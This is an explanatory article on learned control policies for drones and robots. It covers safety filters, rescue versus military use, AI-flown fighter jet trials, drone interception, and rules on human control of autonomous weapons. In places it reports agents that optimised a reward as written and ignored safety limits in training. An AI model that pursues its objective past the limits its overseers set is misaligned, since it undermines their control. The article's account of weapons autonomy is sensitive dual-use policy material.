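Lost-link behaviour is what a drone does when it loses radio contact with its operator. An onboard policy can keep flying the drone without the link, so engineers have to program any other response. After a set number of seconds without a signal, the drone might hover, land, or climb and fly home. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres during a three-second wait. The response needs the same checks as any other backup, because a straight route home may cross a school and an automatic landing may end on a road.

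### Cases that defeat the filter

Sometimes no safe action exists. If a drone rounds a corner at 10 metres per second and detects a wall 8 metres away, no command satisfies the safety condition, so the filter's optimisation has no solution. Engineers have to decide in advance what the filter should do then. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) keeps the motor limits fixed and relaxes the safety condition.

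Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained their filter to choose the action with the least predicted harm, measured by how far any part of the robot entered a protected area. They tested it by pushing a real humanoid near boxes that stood for a person. The robot kept its balance after a light push. After a harder one, it fell away from the boxes, onto its legs and torso. The team did not model impact force or possible injury, so the filter could select a hard blow over a gentle contact that went slightly deeper into the protected area.

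A filter can also fail if its state estimate is wrong. A wrong position estimate led MonoRace into a gate, and a filter using the same estimate would probably have approved the commands. An independent distance sensor would help, and so would the consistency checks that ASTM assigns to the input manager, such as the accelerometer check the Delft team added.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested what happens when satellite positioning is wrong by up to 60 metres. About 65 simulated delivery drones flew crossing routes, and a learned policy told each one to slow down, speed up or hold its speed. Two drones passing within 100 metres of each other counted as a near-collision. One filter checked the policy's commands against the most dangerous positions consistent with the reported ones, and it made no measurable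 difference. Another left the commands alone and gave the policy those pessimistic positions as its input. With that filter, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, averaged over different levels of error.

Zongo and Wei attribute the result to the first filter looking only one second ahead and disrupting longer sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned. The filter was also hand-designed, and the policy had not trained with it, so the result doesn't rule out better filters. Pessimism had a drawback too, because near-collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when positioning was accurate, although that is only about two versus eight over 100 episodes.

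Stopping can be dangerous. If a drone 20 metres up cuts its motors, it hits the ground at about 20 metres per second. Hovering is safer, but only until the battery runs down, and not if the drone is in the path of a rescue helicopter. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. The right backup therefore depends on the situation. The ASTM standard allows for several, but the monitor may select the wrong one.

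The hardest rule to enforce is "do not harm bystanders", because it can't be written in terms of position and speed. Engineers can write a substitute, such as "stay 5 metres from any detected person", and a filter can enforce that. But a drone could obey the substitute and still drop a parcel on someone from 10 metres up, or startle a cyclist into traffic. The drone would also have to break the rule to hand a defibrillator to someone kneeling beside a patient. And the rule doesn't protect anyone the camera fails to detect. Limits on speed, weight and where the drone may fly would remove some of these dangers, but people still have to judge whether a particular flight is worth the remaining risk.

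## Disaster response and military use of the same methods

A policy that steadies a drone in gusty wind is as useful to an army as to a mountain rescue team. Much of robotics is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military purposes. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (Giral, Gomez and Le Clainche, 2024) lists search and rescue, reconnaissance and the protection of critical sites together as uses for drones.

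Some dual-use technologies are much closer to being weapons than others. A flight policy such as MonoRace's is a shared component that can fly a drone but cannot find or attack anything. A four-legged robot is a shared platform, because its owner can mount a gas sensor or a rifle on it. A purpose-built weapon function is a part designed to find, follow or attack a target. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) describe one such part, a policy they built to intercept strike drones in wartime.

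Rescue teams need flight policies but not weapon functions, so restricting flight policies would hinder them far more than restricting weapon functions. Interception is hard to classify. Giral and colleagues, with airports in mind, trained a drone to catch another drone that is trying to escape. Whether that is a weapon function depends largely on what the pursuer carries, such as a net or an explosive.

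### Positioning, radio and terrain

Rescuers and armies can't rely on satellite positioning, because rock and concrete block the signal in mines and collapsed buildings, and an enemy can jam it in war. Their robots then have to work out their position from their own sensors. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes a drone that did this in a forest and among stacked boxes indoors. Its onboard computer estimated its position from camera images and inertial measurements. A learned policy used depth readings to choose a velocity, and a conventional flight controller carried out the command. The policy needed no domain randomisation because the software simplified the noisy depth readings so that they resembled the clean ones in the simulator.

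Position estimates of this kind drift. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance travelled, the robot is 5 metres off after 500 metres, which is enough to send rescuers into the wrong room. The robot can slow down, or return to a place it has already mapped and correct its estimate there. For rescue robots, the main problem is the lack of a satellite signal. In military use, an enemy can also broadcast fake signals, which are worse than none because the position estimate can be far off while the software reports no fault. Military designers therefore have to check every source of position against the others.

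Search robots and armed drones often have to work where radio fails. In an underground competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, robots explored tunnels where signals faded within a few bends. The winning team's walking robots set down radio relays along the way to extend the network. A search robot that loses contact can usually carry on, because the worst result is a late report. It needs enough onboard computing to map and plan alone, and a rule for when to turn back and deliver what it has found. An armed drone needs the same navigation software but a different rule for lost contact, because if it continues its attack, nobody can call it off when the target turns out to be civilian.

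Rough ground affects rescue robots much more than combat aircraft, which mostly fly through empty air. *Athena* (2026) explains that its developers gave their rescue robot tracks with four movable flippers because legged robots, though able to cross a wide range of terrain, carry less and may have trouble on loose rubble. For drones, the difficulty is clutter. In the indoor flights of *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, both crashes in the densest arena happened in cramped pockets between obstacles. The simulated flights had failed in similar places, so the training program could generate more of them. A ground robot in a bombed city faces the same rubble as a rescue robot after an earthquake, so these difficulties depend on the type of machine and hardly at all on whether its purpose is military or rescue.

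### People, opponents and false alarms

A rescue robot has to approach people who may be unable to move out of its way. That favours low speed, low weight and gentle contact, which a racing reward would discourage. In combat, the machine would also have to tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a fighter who is surrendering. It could not make these distinctions from measurements of position and speed. The air-combat trials described below did not test this ability, because the opponent in each was an aircraft agreed on beforehand.

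In military use, unlike in disaster response, a policy faces an enemy who looks for its weak points. Suppose one manoeuvre always defeats a policy, and opponents who move at random try it in one encounter out of 1,000. Random testing would put the failure rate at 0.1 percent, but an opponent who has discovered the manoeuvre will use it in every encounter, raising the rate to 100 percent. Domain randomisation helps with wind and worn motors because these conditions aren't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses. To prepare for opponents, developers instead train policies against other policies that are also improving, which exposes some weak points in simulation. Developers can still miss any trick that none of the simulated opponents found.

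The biggest technical difference between military use and disaster response is probably that disaster response rarely involves a deliberate adversary. Adversaries aren't unique to the military, since an airport trying to catch a stray drone may also face someone trying to evade it.

The cost of a false detection is the biggest practical one. Suppose a drone flies over a disaster area containing 1,000 warm objects, of which 10 are people and 990 are animals, engines or stones heated by the sun. Its engineers can make the detector sensitive or strict:

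| Setting | People detected | False alarms | Alarms that are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 15% |
| Strict | 4 of 10 | 1 of 990 | 80% |

The same trained network can be good enough for rescue work and indefensible for a weapon. Rescuers would choose the sensitive setting because the strict one misses six people, even though checking 59 places to find nine people is tiring. A weapon that attacked whatever its detector reported would hit the wrong thing in 50 of 59 attacks at the sensitive setting, and one time in five even at the strict setting.

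False alarms are a problem in rescue too, because they take up the time of people who could be digging somewhere else. XPRIZE Wildfire, a competition launched in 2023, tested whether teams could avoid them. Teams had to find and put out a dangerous fire within ten minutes in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, and leave decoy fires alone.

### Rescue robots in the field

According to *Athena*, robots were first documented in a disaster response at Chernobyl in 1986, where they measured radiation and helped with the clean-up. Robots also worked at the World Trade Center in 2001 and at Fukushima in 2011. All three deployments came long before walking policies trained in simulation could be expected to work on real stairs.

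The best public test of autonomous search so far was DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021 after three years and $82 million. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes its purpose as helping "military and civilian first responders", so the competition was dual-use from the start. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects in an unfamiliar course of tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. The objects included phones, backpacks, rooms filled with gas and mannequins standing in for survivors. Teams earned a point for each report that named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. DARPA limited the number of reports to discourage guessing, and only one person per team could communicate with the robots.

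CERBERUS, a team of universities and companies that used walking and flying robots, won on a tie-break after it and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 points out of 40. That was a great achievement for 2021, but the top two teams still missed or misplaced 17 objects each, on a course with no fires and no lives at risk.

CERBERUS used reinforcement learning for only part of the work. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a walking controller, trained in simulation, that the team used in an earlier round of the competition in February 2020. It replaced a controller based on a hand-built model of the robot and drove two ANYmal robots through four 60-minute missions, including a steep staircase, without a failure. According to the paper, the developers knew of no earlier use of such a controller in a field competition of this kind. By the formula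 used earlier for tests without failures, four missions are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53 percent.

In the final, CSIRO Data61 used a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning to drive its tracked robots through narrow gaps. For most other tasks, the teams relied on hand-designed software. They built maps by matching laser scans and chose where to go next by looking for the boundary between explored and unexplored space. They also trained object detectors, but on labelled images rather than by trial and error.

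Human supervisors still did a fair amount of steering. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes a mission in the preliminary rounds in which a bug made a walking robot keep turning for home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor began to intervene more after about 38 minutes, and at 54 minutes gave up on autonomous exploration and directed the robot from point to point. The bug was in the hand-written program that decided what the robot should do next, so a better walking policy would not have helped. Another team's supervisor sometimes drove robots by hand through tight spaces. CSIRO Data61's supervisor reviewed each detection before submitting it, which is an easy way to reduce false alarms when somebody is available to look.

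Progress since then has been slower outside competitions than in laboratories. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) reports on a real industrial emergency, during which a German rescue robotics task force used robots to prevent further damage. This is much stronger evidence that robots are useful than any staged course, but the report does not credit reinforcement learning with the result. It describes autonomy as assistance that lightens the operator's work, such as help with exploring or handling objects. It also finds a significant gap between commercial and research robots in these functions, so a fire brigade can't simply buy the technology that won in 2021.

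*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes legged search and rescue as still at the proof-of-concept stage, but reports that legged robots now deliver parcels to front doors. Delivery is easier because a robot that gets stuck can wait for help and try again later.

Researchers often cite earthquakes to justify this work. In 2016, after the earthquake at Amatrice in Italy, a European research team used drones and tracked robots, all steered by people, to make 3D models of two damaged churches. None of the field work described here used a policy trained by reinforcement learning in an earthquake ruin or a wildfire. The forest flights and stair climbs suggest that such policies could handle some of the movement, but those tests did not include smoke, aftershocks or collapsing floors.

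### Learned agents in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme also began in simulation, with dogfights between F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent made of several policies, each specialised for one aspect of a fight, and a further layer that chose between them. The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulation and came second in the tournament.

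According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents that beat humans in the simulator had not yet learned the safety rules of combat training, or even the limits that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Training had optimised the reward as written, as it had when MonoRace's motors overheated.

Agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with a safety pilot in the cockpit. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems and some expected differences from the simulated results. In September 2023 the aircraft flew for two weeks against a human-piloted F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air. The X-62A made 21 test flights between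 December 2022 and September 2023, and the pilots on board never had to take over.

Officials would not tell reporters how many of the dogfights the agents won. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The 21 flights without a takeover support this, but they provide little evidence of how well the agents fought.

*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved in the 2023 dogfights, names the training method that both of these accounts leave out. It says the company's agents trained by reinforcement learning around the clock, in millions of simulated dogfights a day. The best agents went into a league and faced steadily stronger opponents. Before a flight, an agent had to pass tests in simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. The company expected it to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with an advantage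 and to lose fewer than 10 percent of those it started at a disadvantage, but does not publish the results.

Shield AI also found that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one". Test pilots complained that the agent closed in too aggressively before a simulated gunshot, so engineers limited this behavior in training, and the company reports an immediate improvement. Swift's corrections dealt with errors in the simulator. Here the simulator may have been fine, but the reward was missing something fighter pilots know, and finding that kind of error takes an expert who can say what looks wrong.

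The safety filter that Singletary and colleagues tested on the same aircraft in September 2024 came from a separate project, in which human pilots deliberately pushed against the limits.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reported in May 2025 that the X-62A's tests still lacked real sensors, contested surroundings, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. The aircraft has since flown autonomous intercepts using live sensors. Earlier tests gave the agent simulated target data because real sensor readings are noisy and incomplete, and engineers wanted to test one thing at a time, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

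Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reports that an agent carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor on the X-62A to track a real T-38 jet. Tracking a real jet is an advance over tracking a target that exists only in a data file. The announcement omits the number of attempts, whether the T-38 tried to get away, and whether the agent was trained by reinforcement learning.

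Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion agent, which flew the X-62A earlier, trained on billions of simulated missions and then flew more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The company again did not name reinforcement learning, although training on that scale in a simulator suggests something like it. Between flights, engineers adjusted the simulation to match the aircraft's real behaviour and sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours. The team also tested software that monitors whether an agent performs in the air as it did in simulation. Lockheed Martin called the transfer robust, but the reported results do not include how often the agent evaded the missile.

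### Gripen, a standard F-16 and the MQ-20

In May and June 2025, an agent called Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea against another Gripen with a human pilot, with the two aircraft too far apart for the opponents to see each other. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft but only signalled to the safety pilot when to fire, and the pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025), the German company that built Centaur, says it used reinforcement learning with self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself. It claims that Centaur gains decades of experience in 24 hours of training.

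Saab, which makes the Gripen, adds that the team varied the starting distances and speeds and, in some tests, cut off the data that normally comes from command and control. Cutting off this data is a fair test of one kind of lost link, and more testing than most research drones get. Neither company published how often the agent won.

Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported in November 2026 that Saab's own agents had since flown a Gripen E in similar scenarios after millions of hours in simulation. The report mentions "various AI techniques" and an evaluation of the agents' actions against set objectives, which would fit reinforcement learning, but it does not use the term.

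The X-62A is a one-of-a-kind aircraft, so success with it doesn't show that an ordinary fighter could use the same software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The kit controls the aircraft and its sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA did not explain in the announcement how the agent learned. The programme's manager at the time, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how far anyone could trust such agents in a real war.

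Unlike the aircraft described so far, the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, has no pilot on board. On 18 January 2026, its maker GA-ASI (2026), a division of the US company General Atomics, announced that an MQ-20 had intercepted an aircraft flown by a human pilot. The drone tracked its target with an infrared sensor, worked out how to intercept it and simulated firing a weapon. According to the company, the drone did this without human intervention, and a real shot would have destroyed the target. The drone also stayed within the geofenced zones its operators had set. New Atlas' *Autonomous MQ-20 Avenger aces simulated air-to-air kill* gives 18 January as the date of the flight, but the company's announcement gives no flight date.

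The MQ-20 ran what the company calls "government reference autonomy software", and the company does not say in the announcement that any of it came from reinforcement learning. Conventional guidance can also calculate an intercept course, so this flight should not count as evidence for learned policies. The MQ-20 had already taken a simulated shot in a separate demonstration, in which GA-ASI reported a simulated missile hit after the drone intercepted two real aircraft.

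Almost all of this evidence comes from companies selling the systems or agencies paying for them. It shows that agents trained in simulation can fly real fighters through complicated manoeuvres. Outsiders can't tell how reliable these agents are, however, because the fighter programmes have published nothing comparable to the crash reports in MonoRace.

### Chasing other drones

Research on intercepting drones is more open. Giral and colleagues at the Technical University of Madrid used only simulation to train a fixed-wing drone to catch another. During training, there was no wind, and the pursuer always received exact information about itself and its target. A separate learned policy controlled the target, which used two evasion strategies. In the tests, the target could also move at random or follow commands from a person trying to help it escape.

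The team compared several learning algorithms, giving each about a million training steps. PPO did not learn the task within that limit, which is not very surprising because Swift's training with PPO took 100 million steps. DreamerV3, which trains the policy inside a learned model of the world, did about as well against the two unfamiliar strategies as against the familiar ones. TQC matched DreamerV3 on the familiar strategies but did worse and less consistently on the unfamiliar ones. Another algorithm never caught the randomly moving target. Strong gusts, which were absent from training, hardly changed the average results of DreamerV3 and TQC, though TQC's results varied more between episodes.

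The choice of algorithm mattered most when the opponent did something new, which is what separates this task from rescue. The study does not cover real flight, and it assumes that another system has already found the target and measured its position. laSexta's *La IA permite interceptar drones no autorizados en el espacio aéreo* reports that the study has appeared in the journal *Aerospace Science and Technology*. Soledad Le Clainche, one of the researchers, told laSexta that the system could protect airports and critical infrastructure and help control drone traffic over cities.

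Real flights are more recent. Gavin and colleagues still needed motion capture, a simulated target and a computer on the ground to run the policy. Van Hamersveld and colleagues went further in October 2026 with a policy trained in simulation using PPO, which intercepted manoeuvring fixed-wing aircraft in real flight using a single onboard camera. In simulation, it outperformed two conventional guidance methods under most conditions. The team did not fly those methods for comparison, so the policy's advantage in real flight is unproven.

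The paper presents the work as defence against long-range strike drones, which are cheap enough to overwhelm conventional air defences. Small interceptor drones already exist, but people steer them by hand. Unlike a racing policy, this one is designed for use in a weapon, and its method is public.

### Should the methods be public?

Bahnam and colleagues briefly discuss military use at the end of their paper on MonoRace. They write that its speed immediately suggests military applications, where "fast flight has not only offensive but also defensive utility". They hope and expect that the main uses will be civilian. Most autonomous drones now fly more slowly than is efficient, so a faster policy could extend their range. With small changes to the reward, the policy could also slow down where safety requires it. Military interest predates MonoRace. In 2019 the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin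 co-organised a racing series with a million-dollar prize, and the Delft group won it.

Supporters of publishing such work argue first that it speeds up rescue and defence. This is clearly true for components. Developers have used the published PPO algorithm to train racing drones, walking robots and van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* credits open-source designs, along with cheaper motors and sensors, with making such robots more widely available. It is harder to show that publication helps people trapped under rubble. If commercial rescue robots lag behind research robots, as *Lessons from the Field* reports, then there are too few companies and too little money to turn papers into products, and more papers won't fix that. The case for urgency is stronger in defence, because a country under nightly drone attack could use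 a better interceptor now.

The counterargument is that publication makes weapons cheaper. Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, compare MonoRace's victory to AlphaGo's defeat of human Go champions, and argue that the US military has overlooked what it means for armed drones. Computing power is not an obstacle, since MonoRace's control network runs on a microcontroller. But how much a published method helps depends on who reads it. A government that can hire Shield AI or Helsing gains little from a university's paper. A small armed group could in principle gain more, but it would still have to build and test a reliable machine, and the Delft team's experience with cables and accelerometers suggests that this takes a lot of work. Groups between these two, with competent engineers but no research laboratory, may benefit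 most.

Defenders read the same papers as attackers. Publication is worthwhile on balance if open interceptor designs save more lives than are lost to open attack designs, but the reverse could just as easily be true. This is the main point of disagreement, and there is little evidence for either side. Racing results can't resolve it, because a race involves neither an attacker nor a defender.

Even people who think publication does harm have to show that restrictions would prevent that harm. Some robot makers have tried restricting themselves. In October 2022 six companies, including Boston Dynamics, ANYbotics and Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to look into customers' plans where possible. These companies made many of the legged robots in the experiments described here, so the pledge covers an important part of the market.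 But it deals only with the robots themselves, and it can't stop a buyer from attaching a weapon to one. It also doesn't bind companies that didn't sign, such as Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot had appeared with a rifle at a US Army trade show in 2021. The signatories also qualified the pledge by saying they had no objection to existing technology that governments use to defend themselves.

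Export controls have legal force but don't cover most of the research. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate their controls on dual-use goods, exempts basic scientific research and technology in the public domain, including published papers and free simulators. Its entry for drones depends largely on how long they can fly. That suits large surveillance aircraft, but a racing drone can fly for only minutes, however good its control policy is. Controls can slow the sale of complete long-range drones, special sensors and unpublished know-how, but they can't withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have already downloaded.

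Researchers can also put pressure on one another. In 2018 more than 50 of them, led by the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over a laboratory it had opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. (KAIST later entered a drone in the tournament that MonoRace won.) The boycott shows that pressure can work on a university that cares about its reputation abroad, but it would have less effect on a weapons company and none on a secret programme. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued against banning research on autonomous weapons, because machines that feel no fear or anger might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

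The case for limiting publication is weakest for components such as PPO, domain randomisation and walking controllers, which are already public and which rescue robots depend on. It is stronger for work that combines such components into a complete weapon function, because withholding those details would barely hinder rescuers. Even then, a journal would have to decide how to handle a paper like the Madrid study, whose method could protect an airport if the pursuer carried a net but could also be used in a weapon.

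## Human control and the rules that apply

Centaur, the agent that flew a Gripen fighter, had a human in the loop for firing, because the safety pilot had to approve the shot. It had a human on the loop for steering, because the pilot didn't approve each turn but could take back control. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or can intervene.

A machine can have a different degree of control for each function, so "in the loop" means little until someone names the act it refers to. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out, these terms aren't universally agreed legal categories either. The US Department of Defense has its own terms for weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches them to the loop terms:

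| Degree of control | What a person does | Closest Pentagon term |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each critical act | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| On the loop | Can intervene, but doesn't have to approve | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
| Out of the loop | Neither | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a human on the loop can stop it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person must choose the target but may be unable to call off the attack. For example, a homing missile that nobody can recall is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

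### Faster than a person can react

Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at about 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 milliseconds for expert human pilots. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Racing pilots already know the course, but someone deciding whether a truck is military may need several seconds, and the drone travels 20 metres every second. If a person had to approve every movement, either the drone would have to slow down to human speed or the person would have to approve movements without thinking about them.

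A stop button is also of limited use. Suppose a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, and the drone then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it travels

$$20\times 1.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times 5}=70\ \text{m}$$

before it stops. The button can stop a drone that is heading for the wrong village, but not one that is about to hit a gate.

For fast machines, most of the control has to come before the start, when a person sets the task, the area, the time limit and the permitted targets. Suppose civilian vehicles that a weapon would mistake for its target turn up at a rate $\rho$ of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area $A$ for a time $T$, the average number it meets is

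$$N=\rho A T$$

The expected number of vehicles is 0.05 in one square kilometre over 15 minutes, and rises to 100 across 100 square kilometres over five hours. The weapon and its software are the same in both cases, but the person who launched it has a fair idea of what it will hit only in the first.

According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), AI takes control of many drones in the war in Ukraine for the last 500 metres of the attack. At 30 metres per second, that takes about 17 seconds, which is long enough for a person to change their mind if they still have a picture and a working link. Jamming is probably a harder problem in such an attack than human reaction time.

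### Able to act alone, used with approval

Some weapons could attack by themselves but have a person approve each attack. Just Security cites the Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described stricter control, with the operator making the final decision to attack or abort. The same drone could therefore be used with a human in or on the loop, and the difference might be one software setting or one order.

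The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it can be to establish afterwards how much control people had over a weapon. Its manufacturer says that a person carries out its precision strikes. A UN report in 2021 described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to the operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Investigators can't always tell from a weapon's wreckage what its users had told it to do, even when they can work out what its software was able to do.

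Israel's Harpy has been able to search for enemy radars and attack them since the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. It uses no learned policy. Radars transmit signals, which makes finding one much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian.

The Pentagon's two main definitions overlap for weapons like the Altius. An autonomous weapon *can* select and engage targets alone, while a semi-autonomous one is *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can attack alone but isn't permitted to seems to meet both definitions. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its senior review if their users don't intend them to act autonomously in any mode. Such a drone may therefore reach the troops without that review, as long as nobody plans to have it attack alone.

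### Four hard cases

If an operator picks a truck on the screen and the enemy jams the link when the drone is 500 metres away, the drone may continue towards the same truck. It then remains semi-autonomous under the directive, because a person selected the target and the software only guides the drone to it. Similarly, in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, according to Just Security.

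Without a link, nobody can stop the drone if a bus full of civilians pulls up beside the truck. That risk is much smaller over 17 seconds than over ten minutes of waiting for the truck to come out of a tunnel. The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, and otherwise to break off or get more input. A drone without a link can't get more input, so it has to break off. If the drone loses the truck and looks for another, the software is selecting the target and the weapon is acting autonomously.

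A Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, may have crossed this line. According to Outlook India, an investigation by *The New York Times* found that people directed the drone to the station and software then chose what to hit, apparently propane tanks. Choosing the place is a form of control, but a petrol station contains people and cars as well as tanks.

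The directive lets an operator select a specific target group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank doesn't count as one. A formation that scatters is harder to classify. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, whose tanks have since split up to take cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be 10 kilometres away, somewhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. Just Security finds the directive unclear on whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one. If the drones had followed each tank from the start, the operator's choice would arguably still hold. If they only recognise the model, they are attacking a type of target, so they should request a new decision or turn back.

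One person supervising many drones can be in the loop in name only. Suppose 20 drones each request approval for an attack every two minutes, and a careful decision takes 15 seconds. The supervisor can handle only eight drones. With 20, each request gets 6 seconds unless the supervisor lets some wait. Control can be even weaker when the supervisor is on the loop. A supervisor who watches each drone in turn for 5 seconds takes 100 seconds to check all 20. If an attack takes 10 seconds from the drone's choice of target to impact, it will usually be over before the supervisor looks at that drone. Freezing every attack until someone responds would restore control, but it would also remove much of the advantage of having 20 drones.

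A rescue drone may have to decide whom to reach first. Suppose it carries one life jacket and finds three people on a dry roof a minute away and one person in rising water three minutes away in the opposite direction. A policy rewarded for the number of people it reaches will go to the roof. The engineers who wrote that reward made a triage decision, perhaps without noticing. The drone has time to report what it found and wait ten seconds for an answer. If it has no link, it should follow priorities the rescue service approved in advance and record what it saw so that someone can review the choice.

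### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US delegation to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. A gun that shoots down missiles at sea leaves little time for human judgment, but there are also few civilians it could mistake for missiles. This flexibility makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular weapon violates the standard.

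The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes one that selects targets without an operator. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than this. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. When the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

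The directive mainly sets a procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the military fields it, with two of them taking part in both reviews. In the first review, they check that:

- the design allows appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon will keep to the intended time and area;
- the plan for using it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets;
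- the developers have a plan for realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the officials look at the test results, the operators' training and the final legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The other main exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a provision Congress has since passed on notification of these waivers.

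The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and that unintended attacks be reduced to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate. The number of trials a weapon needs would depend on that rate, and can be thousands for rare failures. Engineers must also test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features, and a changed algorithm that falls outside the original approval needs a new senior review. A weapon that updated its own policy every few seconds in flight could hardly meet these requirements.

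KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects about a separate set of principles, issued in a 2021 memo. Four officials said their project's requirements didn't follow the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps with training on the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, but the results suggest that written guidance alone doesn't ensure that projects follow it.

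### A late update and a new command

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI that stays "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. The chain of command, not the supplier, would then have the power to stop such a system.

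The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have announced an updated directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. An unpublished update is possible, because in April the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revised doctrine describes a shift from people initiating actions ("in the loop") to AI initiating them while people monitor ("on the loop"). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the revised doctrine, because the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

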